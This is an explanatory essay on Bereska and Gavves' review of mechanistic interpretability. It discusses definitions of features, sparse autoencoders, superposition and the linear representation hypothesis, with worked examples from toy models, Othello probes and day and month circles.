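# Bereska and Gavves on features, superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

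## The review and its two definitions of a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Researchers study the numbers inside a network to try to recover the procedure that turns an input into an output. The network learns these numbers from data, so it comes without a description of its parts. Researchers have to work out what the parts are, and most of them call the parts features.

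Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves of the University of Amsterdam surveyed this field in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They posted a first version in April 2024, and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the final one that August. They set out to collect the field's concepts and methods and to judge how the work could help AI safety and how it could backfire, for instance by helping developers build more capable systems. In the third section, which covers the concepts, they give two definitions of a feature that do not always agree.

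### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a unit in a network that computes one number, its activation, for each input. Neurons come in layers, and a layer's activations together form a vector. If a layer has three neurons that output 3, 4 and 0 for some input, the vector is (3, 4, 0). This vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. In a language model, that space has hundreds or thousands of axes.

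A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, drawn as an arrow in that space. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) weights the first neuron by 0.6, the second by 0.8 and the third by 0. The example vector's component along this direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is also a direction, and the first neuron's is (1, 0, 0).

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks have more features to represent than neurons to represent them with. Researchers therefore look for features among the other directions, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It works in two steps:

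1. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one number for every entry on the list, setting negative results to zero: $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b)$.
2. The decoder multiplies each entry's number by that entry's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction: $x' = \sum_i f_i d_i$.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimise $\|x - x'\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i |f_i|$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activation, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. The penalty keeps the sums short. Suppose the list contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The autoencoder can rewrite (3, 4, 0) exactly as 3 of the first entry plus 4 of the second, for a total activation of 7. It can also use 5 of the third entry alone, which the penalty favours because the total activation is only 5.

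In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. They trained lists of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors. Many researchers call the entries features, but whether an entry is a feature depends on the definition, so "entry" is the safer word.

### Features as indivisible units

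The review's Definition 1 describes features as the fundamental units of a network's representation, which do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Bereska and Gavves take the exact meaning of this from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). That paper first appeared in May 2024, so Bereska and Gavves must have added the passage that relies on it when they revised the review.

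Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function. For each input in some subset of all inputs, it returns a list of $d$ numbers, and the feature is active on that subset. When $d$ is larger than one, the list might be a single thing or might be several things that someone has stapled together. To find out, one may rotate and shift the axes in any way and then cut the list into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes meets either of two conditions:

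- It is separable: $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so that knowing $a$ reveals nothing about $b$.
- It is a mixture: the inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of the groups $b$ is always zero. The parts take turns and are never active together.

A feature that meets neither condition, however one turns the axes, is irreducible.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of place names. A network might store a location as a pair of numbers, but if the two vary independently, they are two features. For actual places they are only roughly independent, since which latitudes have towns depends partly on longitude. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, with one axis for each breed. A token that refers to a poodle does not also refer to a beagle, so the many-dimensional "breed" feature splits into a separate feature for each breed.

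Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the paper adds two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information is how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that any one direction places close to zero. A good candidate for irreducibility has a high separability index and a low mixture index compared with ordinary groups of directions from the same network.

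The probabilities in this test are calculated over a body of text, so using a different body of text could change the result even if the network stays the same. A candidate that consists of a single number passes automatically because it can't be split.

The functions in this test take inputs, but Bereska and Gavves want a definition that also covers abstract concepts that a network might form while reasoning and that match no particular pattern in its input. They propose a more general definition, in which a feature must not reduce to combinations or mixtures of other independent components within the model's own representations. They give no formula for this version, and anyone applying it would first have to decide which distribution the independence refers to.

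### Features that people cannot read

Bereska and Gavves deliberately do not require that a person can understand a feature. They accept that networks and people may arrive at similar concepts, known as natural abstractions, but they see no guarantee that people will recognise everything a network learns. They expect networks' concepts to diverge further from human ones as models become more capable. If the aim is to find out what a network represents, a definition limited to familiar concepts would rule out some answers in advance.

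Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier is responding to patterns in the data that predict the label but that people cannot see. Until then, researchers had mostly treated these errors as malfunctions.

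In their main experiment, they took an image, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say cat. They altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They did this to the whole training set and trained a new classifier on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a human, yet the new classifier reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. Only the tiny alterations linked the images to their labels, so the alterations must have carried information that also holds for real cats.

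The experiment is strong evidence that some useful patterns are invisible to people. It does not show that all adversarial examples exploit such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged other causes in a footnote. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates samples that exploit patterns in the data from those with another cause, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the invisible patterns are, arguing that a model should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful patterns alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a milder reading in which many of the patterns are small, highly predictive pieces of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

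This evidence also does not fully match Definition 1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from the input to a number, and they did not ask whether their invisible patterns were indivisible. Their result supports defining features without requiring that humans understand them, but it does not show whether a network has any basic units that humans cannot understand.

### Features as the neurons of a larger network

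The review's alternative, Definition 2, describes features as the elements that a network would ideally assign to individual neurons if it had as many neurons as it needed. Bereska and Gavves credit this definition to Bricken and colleagues, but the idea is a year older and comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which considered three working definitions.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. They found this too loose, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" is also a function of the input but seems to be only a blend. The second counts only properties that humans can understand. They objected that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might pick up on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They wrote the paper with the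 third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in capable vision models.

Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition was slightly circular and declined to commit to it. They wrote that it was probably important "to not prematurely attach to a definition", and in a note they cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how research reshapes its own definitions. A year later, Bricken and colleagues described features as a basic set of meaningful directions from which more complex directions can be built, but took no position on whether a network is really composed of features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact. The review's boxed definitions look more settled than the definitions in these sources.

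Definition 2 is also hard to check, because nobody has the imaginary network. Bricken and colleagues trained a possible approximation, a network in which features cannot overlap, and found that single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

The two definitions often pick out the same things when a feature consists of one number, but a feature that needs two numbers is harder. Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates that depend on each other, so the circle is neither separable nor a mixture, and it is one feature under Definition 1.

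But a neuron outputs one number, so no single neuron can hold the circle, however many neurons there are. The larger network in Definition 2 could instead use two neurons, one per coordinate, though neither would mean anything alone. Or it could use seven, one for each day, which would replace the circle with a mixture like the dog breeds. So there are two or seven features under Definition 2, but only one under Definition 1.

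Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. Engels and colleagues argue that an autoencoder could cover a circle with two entries, but the sparsity penalty discourages this because both would have to be active at once. It is more likely to learn many entries that point to different places around the circle, each active for a small arc. To recover the circle, the researchers had to group entries with similar directions and treat each group as a unit.

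The definitions can also conflict in the other direction. A very large network might have enough neurons to represent "blue square" separately from "blue" and "square". Definition 2 would then count the combination as a feature, which Definition 1 is meant to prevent. Definition 1 seems to better describe what researchers are looking for, since it does not depend on how an imaginary network would allocate its neurons, though it does depend on indivisible units existing.

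### The search for indivisible units

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a sparse autoencoder with a long enough list might arrive at the true features. In the same paper they reported feature splitting, which complicates this conjecture. In a short list, one entry responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a longer list, three entries replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If every longer list splits the entries of the shorter one, it is unclear which list contains the true features.

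Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be divided further). They trained eight autoencoders, with lists of 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They also used two existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

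To test whether a list was complete, they moved entries into it from a longer list, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the shorter list was missing that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the shorter list already had the information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted entries by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 list, 657 had no close match in the list of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it is active, the reconstruction error of the shorter list rises by 0.589, about twice the rise for the longer list. Short lists therefore omit some information entirely, rather than just describing it coarsely.

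To test atomicity, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions that an ordinary one had learned. It represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The parts of the rugby direction included sports, words that begin with R and references to Ireland. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five directions they belonged to, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

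This is good evidence that many entries are composites, but it doesn't show that they are only composites. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of the "Einstein" direction may be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and none of the largest autoencoders.

Leask and colleagues attribute the composites to the penalty on total activation. If the first neuron stands for "blue" and the second for "square", the vector (3, 4, 0) represents a blue square. Describing it with two entries gives a total activation of 7, while a single "blue square" entry gives 5. Given three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder with spare capacity will therefore tend to learn nine combinations instead of six basic entries. The formal test of irreducibility would detect this if applied to colour and shape together,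 because the two vary independently, but not if applied to the "blue square" entry alone, because a single number can't be split in two. Leask and colleagues' standard for an atomic entry is therefore stricter than the irreducibility test.

An obvious reply is that all this is evidence against sparse autoencoders, not against the concept of an indivisible feature. The best support for this reply comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*. They found an entry in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". A separate entry for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for the initial letter. When they removed that component, switching the entry off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the letter. They call this absorption,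 and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

They then reproduced it using features they already knew. They made artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an autoencoder with exactly four entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The entry for feature 0 was now inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 became a blend of both. The reconstruction was still perfect and the penalty was lower, even though the autoencoder had failed to recover the features used to make the activations.

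That defends the concept only partly, because Chanin and colleagues put the units into the artificial case themselves, and nobody has done that for a language model. Bereska and Gavves have since met the problem in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), where they and their co-authors needed to count a network's features. They compared the task to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. On a small artificial task, the count levelled off as the list grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. The levelling off is some reason to think the number is not arbitrary, but a person chooses the strength of the penalty, and the penalty also produces composites and absorption. (Their autoencoder shares its weights between encoder and decoder, which they say can prevent absorption but may reduce accuracy.)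 They list among the limitations that "feature granularity remains fundamentally ambiguous", and that it is uncertain whether researchers who use longer lists are discovering features or creating them.

Work from 2026 has not removed the ambiguity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of autoencoders and found that the entries that contribute most to the total activation are systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard test suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Zhang and Wang still treat one entry per concept as the ideal, but they define it relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and they assume that each layer has an appropriate number of concepts without saying how to find it. On that account, "algebra"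 and "mathematics" could each be a proper unit, depending on what the analyst wants to explain, which Definition 1 does not take into account. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several list sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

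## Neurons with several meanings and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for both cats and cars. A person can't tell from its high activation alone whether the image contains a cat or a car. Polysemantic neurons seem to be especially common in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

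### Privileged bases

In some layers, there is no reason to expect single neurons to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues explain this using word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that read the embeddings are adjusted by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel out. The model's outputs stay the same, but each axis of the embedding space now stands for something different.

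Other layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats the neurons differently from other directions. This is usually because an activation function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). Rotating the vector by 90 degrees first gives (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4). The choice of axes therefore affects what the layer computes. This can make a network more likely to align its features with its neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

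### Explanations of polysemanticity

Bereska and Gavves list three possible explanations. The simplest is that the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make both neurons monosemantic without changing any information. Rotating the axes can therefore change whether neurons are polysemantic, but it doesn't change the angles between feature directions.

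Another explanation is noise during training. Dropout, a common training technique, switches neurons off at random. A feature that depends on one neuron vanishes whenever that neuron is off. Spreading each feature over several neurons is safer, but features then have to share neurons. Bereska and Gavves credit this idea to Marshall and Kirchner, who analysed polysemanticity in 2024 using coding theory, the study of how to transmit messages reliably.

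The remaining explanation is a shortage of neurons, which the review presents as Hypothesis 1, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Because the features' directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak false signal for several others, called interference. The hypothesis is that the benefit of representing many more features outweighs this interference.

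The review's list is incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least one neuron available per feature. Even in these networks, the random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations can keep them there. A polysemantic neuron by itself is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

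### How many features fit

A layer of $N$ neurons has room for only $N$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $N$. One proof picks $M$ directions at random, using a coin flip to set each neuron's weight to $+1/\sqrt{N}$ or $-1/\sqrt{N}$. The cosine of the angle between two directions is then an average of $N$ random values, each +1 or −1. The chance that this cosine exceeds a tolerance $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-N\mu^2/2}$. Since there are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, some choice of directions keeps every pair within the tolerance as long as $M < e^{N\mu^2/4}$.

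With 1,000 neurons and a tolerance of 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, this guarantees room for about 22,000 directions. With 2,000 neurons it guarantees room for about 485 million.

The network also has to recover the features, and small overlaps between their directions add up when several features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature's value.

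Suppose at most $k$ of the $M$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. If any two directions overlap by at most $\mu$, the interference on one feature can reach about $k\mu$. Keeping the overlaps below $\epsilon/k$ therefore keeps the error below $\epsilon$, and random directions achieve this with on the order of $k^2\log M/\epsilon^2$ neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, linear accessibility requires at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(M/k)$ neurons, so no arrangement can do much better. If the decoder instead searches for the combination of features with the smallest total absolute value that fits the activations, an older result from compressed sensing shows that on the order of $k\log(M/k)$ neurons are enough.

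In both cases the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, but the methods differ in how many features can be active together. Ten times as many active features require roughly ten times as many neurons with the search, but roughly a hundred times as many with weighted sums. A network's next layer can't run such a search in one step. It can add a bias and an activation function to each weighted sum, but Garg and colleagues prove that this barely helps to tell whether a feature is present.

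These worst-case bounds require the readout to work for every combination of up to $k$ features. A network that only needs to be right on average could use fewer neurons. The bounds also describe how much room there is, not whether trained networks use it.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to see whether superposition would appear. They invented the features themselves, so they could check how the network stored each one. The input $x$ is a list of feature values, and the network has to reproduce it after squeezing it through a smaller number of neurons:

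1. It computes the activations $h = Wx$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$.
2. It reconstructs the features as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where $b$ is a list of learned biases.

Training minimises $\sum_x\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

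With five features and two neurons, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

They also trained a linear version without the ReLU, and it never stored more features than it had neurons. Its loss behaves like

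$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, and because the overlaps are squared, negative interference increases it as much as positive interference does. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so when only one feature is active, negative interference on the others adds no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

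The pentagon can be worked through by hand. As an illustration, take five equally important features, A to E, whose directions are 72 degrees apart, and suppose that an active feature always has the value 1. Give each direction a squared length of 1.447 and each feature a bias of −0.447. A feature then contributes 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to each neighbour's and −1.171 to each of the other two. After adding the bias and applying the ReLU, the outputs are:

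| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. If two neighbouring features are active, its outputs for both are too high. If A and C are active, its outputs for both are zero, and its output for B, which is inactive, is 0.45.

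Whether this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active only 2.3% of the time. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is then about 0.03. Giving two features their own neurons and always guessing the average for the other three would give about 0.14. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active 81% of the time, and the pentagon does worse, with an error of about 1.5 compared with 0.75 for the alternative.

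In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved a similar result for a close variant of the toy model that has no biases, treats all features as equally important, and raises each output to an odd power $m$ instead of applying a ReLU. They measured how much the network reduces the error compared with always outputting zero. The best possible reduction is proportional to the number of neurons $N$ if feature directions don't overlap. Overlap increases this to $N^m$, provided there are more than $N^m$ features and each is active no more than about one time in $N^m$. For ten neurons and $m = 3$, the reduction is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, ignoring constants. When features are active more often, the proven upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the size of the benefit is less certain.

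All of this concerns networks that only have to copy predefined features. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Features that occur together

The features in these experiments occur independently, which is unrealistic for language. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely than usual to mention December. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real word patterns. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. The network had to compress this record and then reconstruct it.

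They found that interference can help the network reconstruct words. If two words always appeared together, they could share one direction, and each would be evidence for the other. Real words are less closely linked, but the same effect appears. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with the surrounding words present than when it was the only word in the input. The negative bias and the ReLU helped prevent false positives when the related words appeared without "Beatles".

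This qualifies the result about linear networks. Prieto and colleagues define superposition as overlapping feature directions that some decoder can still read accurately. By this definition, a linear decoder can be enough when features are correlated. For the twelve months, whose directions all overlapped, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance. The months formed a circle, much like the days of the week in the language models Engels and colleagues studied. With a looser threshold of 50%, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words in one 800-neuron network, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

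Networks relied more on helpful interference when they had few neurons or when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues can't yet say exactly when networks use it instead of the filtering in the toy model, and their record of which words appear is much simpler than a language model's representation. Still, treating all overlap as harmful noise now looks too simple.

### Measuring superposition

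None of this gives a way to measure superposition in an ordinary trained network, where nobody has a list of the true features. Bereska and colleagues estimate it from a sparse autoencoder in three steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on many inputs and calculate each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation.
2. Calculate the entropy of the shares, $H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, and from it the number of effective features, $F = e^H$.
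3. Divide by the number of neurons to get $\psi = F/N$. They count a layer as being in superposition if $\psi$ is above 1.

$F$ is 4 when four entries have equal shares, and about 1.2 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

This differs slightly from the quantity in Hypothesis 1, which counts features however rarely they are active. Bereska and colleagues note that a network might use 1,000 interpretable features but have an $F$ of only 50 because most of them are rare. If its layer had 100 neurons, $\psi$ would be 0.5, which means no superposition by the new definition, even though the layer would have ten times as many features as neurons. The difference could matter a lot, because the toy model stores rare features in superposition with the least error.

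To test the measure, they trained 100 toy models that each squeezed 20 features into five neurons. The autoencoders' estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. This shows that the autoencoder step loses little information in these toy models, where the features are known, but the same may not hold for a language model.

They then applied the measure to several kinds of network:

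- **Dropout.** In small networks trained on a logic task, dropout reduced effective features by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that spreading each feature over several neurons leaves room for fewer features. Accuracy also fell, so some of the reduction may simply reflect networks that had learned less.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** They compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As the number of dimensions fell, $\psi$ rose towards 1 but did not pass it, and with further compression the models stopped working. The likely reason is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so there is little sparsity to exploit.
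- **A language model.** In Pythia-70M, a small language model, effective features peaked in an early layer. The paper's text gives 5,600 for this layer, while a figure caption gives 10,000. With 512 dimensions, $\psi$ would be about 11 or about 20, so both counts imply a lot of superposition, but neither is safe to quote as the result.

They also tested an idea from Elhage and colleagues that, if adversarial attacks exploit interference, training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, adversarial training raised the number of effective features on two-class tasks, to as much as twice the original level, but often cut it on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them, even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number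 in the deepest layers rose to as much as four times the original.

Resistance to attack can therefore improve while superposition increases. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, though it could still play a smaller role. Bereska and colleagues did not manipulate superposition directly, and some results didn't fit their pattern. For example, two-class networks occasionally had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

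The dropout result changes the 2024 account the most. The review offered redundancy and superposition as alternative explanations for polysemantic neurons. Dropout reduced superposition in the 2025 experiments, but if Marshall and Kirchner are right, it makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues conclude that superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, but that polysemantic neurons can exist without it. Their evidence is incomplete because they measured only superposition and relied on the earlier work for the effect on polysemanticity. The two-neuron example above makes the same point without any measurement.

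The measure has limits beyond the choice of list size and penalty. It assumes that features are directions and contribute independently, but the correlated words in Prieto and colleagues' experiments violate the second assumption. It also examines one layer at a time, so it can miss features spread across several. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count. That advice fits the dropout and adversarial results well, but it is harder to reconcile with treating $\psi = 1$ as the boundary of superposition, which requires an accurate count.

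### Training for monosemantic neurons

One response to polysemanticity is to train networks without it. Bereska and Gavves describe an attempt that used a different activation function, the softmax linear unit, which increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made other neurons harder to interpret. Bereska and Gavves doubt that engineering monosemantic networks would be practical without "orders of magnitude more compute".

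The capacity results support Bereska and Gavves on how many neurons it takes to avoid superposition. Giving every feature its own neuron requires as many neurons as features, whereas with overlapping directions and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons need only grow with the logarithm of the number of features. More compute would allow a larger network and ease the shortage of neurons, but it might not be enough, because training would still have to give each feature its own neuron. The networks that Lecomte and others studied had more than enough neurons to do this and still became polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in a network designed to prevent overlap.

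## Features as directions: the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Bereska and Gavves state it without qualification in their boxed Hypothesis 2, "Features are directions in activation space", but in the surrounding text they claim only that networks "frequently" represent high-level features this way. They then open their discussion of circuits with "Having defined features as directions in activation space", although neither of their definitions mentions directions.

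The wording matters if someone finds a feature that is not a direction. A single such feature would refute the boxed hypothesis, but the version with "frequently" allows for exceptions. If features are directions by definition, no counterexample is possible, because anything that is not a direction would not count as a feature.

### The case for directions

Bereska and Gavves base their argument for the hypothesis on how layers compute. Each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. More complicated encodings would take several layers to decode. This explains why directions would be convenient, but training could still produce something else. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that next-word training favours linear structure,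 but these cover only the final layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

The oldest evidence for the hypothesis is arithmetic on word vectors. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if gender were one fixed direction. How well this arithmetic works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

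Linear probes provide further evidence. Researchers have trained them to read many properties off language models' activations, including the sentiment of a review and the latitude of a place. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model by adding a direction to its activations during a run and checking whether the output changes to match. For example, researchers at Anthropic increased a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the bridge.

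Bereska and Gavves also count the success of sparse autoencoders as evidence for the hypothesis. This is weaker support, because an autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions, whatever the network does. Some searches for linear structure have failed. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and others, who found linear encodings of relations that are common in training data, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

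### The Othello board

A failed search can also mean that the researchers looked for the wrong feature. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. They gave it only lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without the rules or the board. It still learned to pick a legal next move 99.99% of the time.

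Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the network kept track of the board. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% or more for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the network did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

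In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for a different feature, namely whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4–98.7% |
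| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest state of each square would give 61.8%. (The linear figures for black and white are somewhat lower than Li and colleagues' own, but the contrast is the same.)

The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, so it may seem odd that only one of them is linear. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activations hold $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe then computes $w_1m + w_2t + b$, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

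- The black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding their two scores gives $2b$, so $b$ must be positive.
- The white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding their scores also gives $2b$, so $b$ must be negative.

No choice of weights lets a linear probe do both, but a non-linear probe can, because it can combine $m$ and $t$ before classifying the square. The linear probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which probably accounts for much of its 75% accuracy.

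Nanda and colleagues then used the directions for steering. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step using a non-linear probe, reduced it to 0.12.

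This is good evidence that the network uses "mine" and "yours". It also shows a risk in how researchers test the hypothesis, because they can respond to any failed linear probe by proposing that the real feature is a different one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. The Othello reinterpretation made a further prediction about steering that turned out to be right, so it was more than a convenient relabelling. Without such a test, choosing a new feature would provide little evidence about the hypothesis.

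### Circles for days and months

Bereska and Gavves regard the circles that Engels and colleagues found as a much clearer counterexample. Engels and colleagues grouped similar autoencoder entries, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group had the days of the week in order around a circle, and others had the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 GPT-2 groups with their measures of irreducibility, and the three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

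They then looked for tasks where a model might use the circles. One set of prompts asked for a day, as in "Two days from Monday is", and another asked for a month.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, so having a circle is not enough to do the task.

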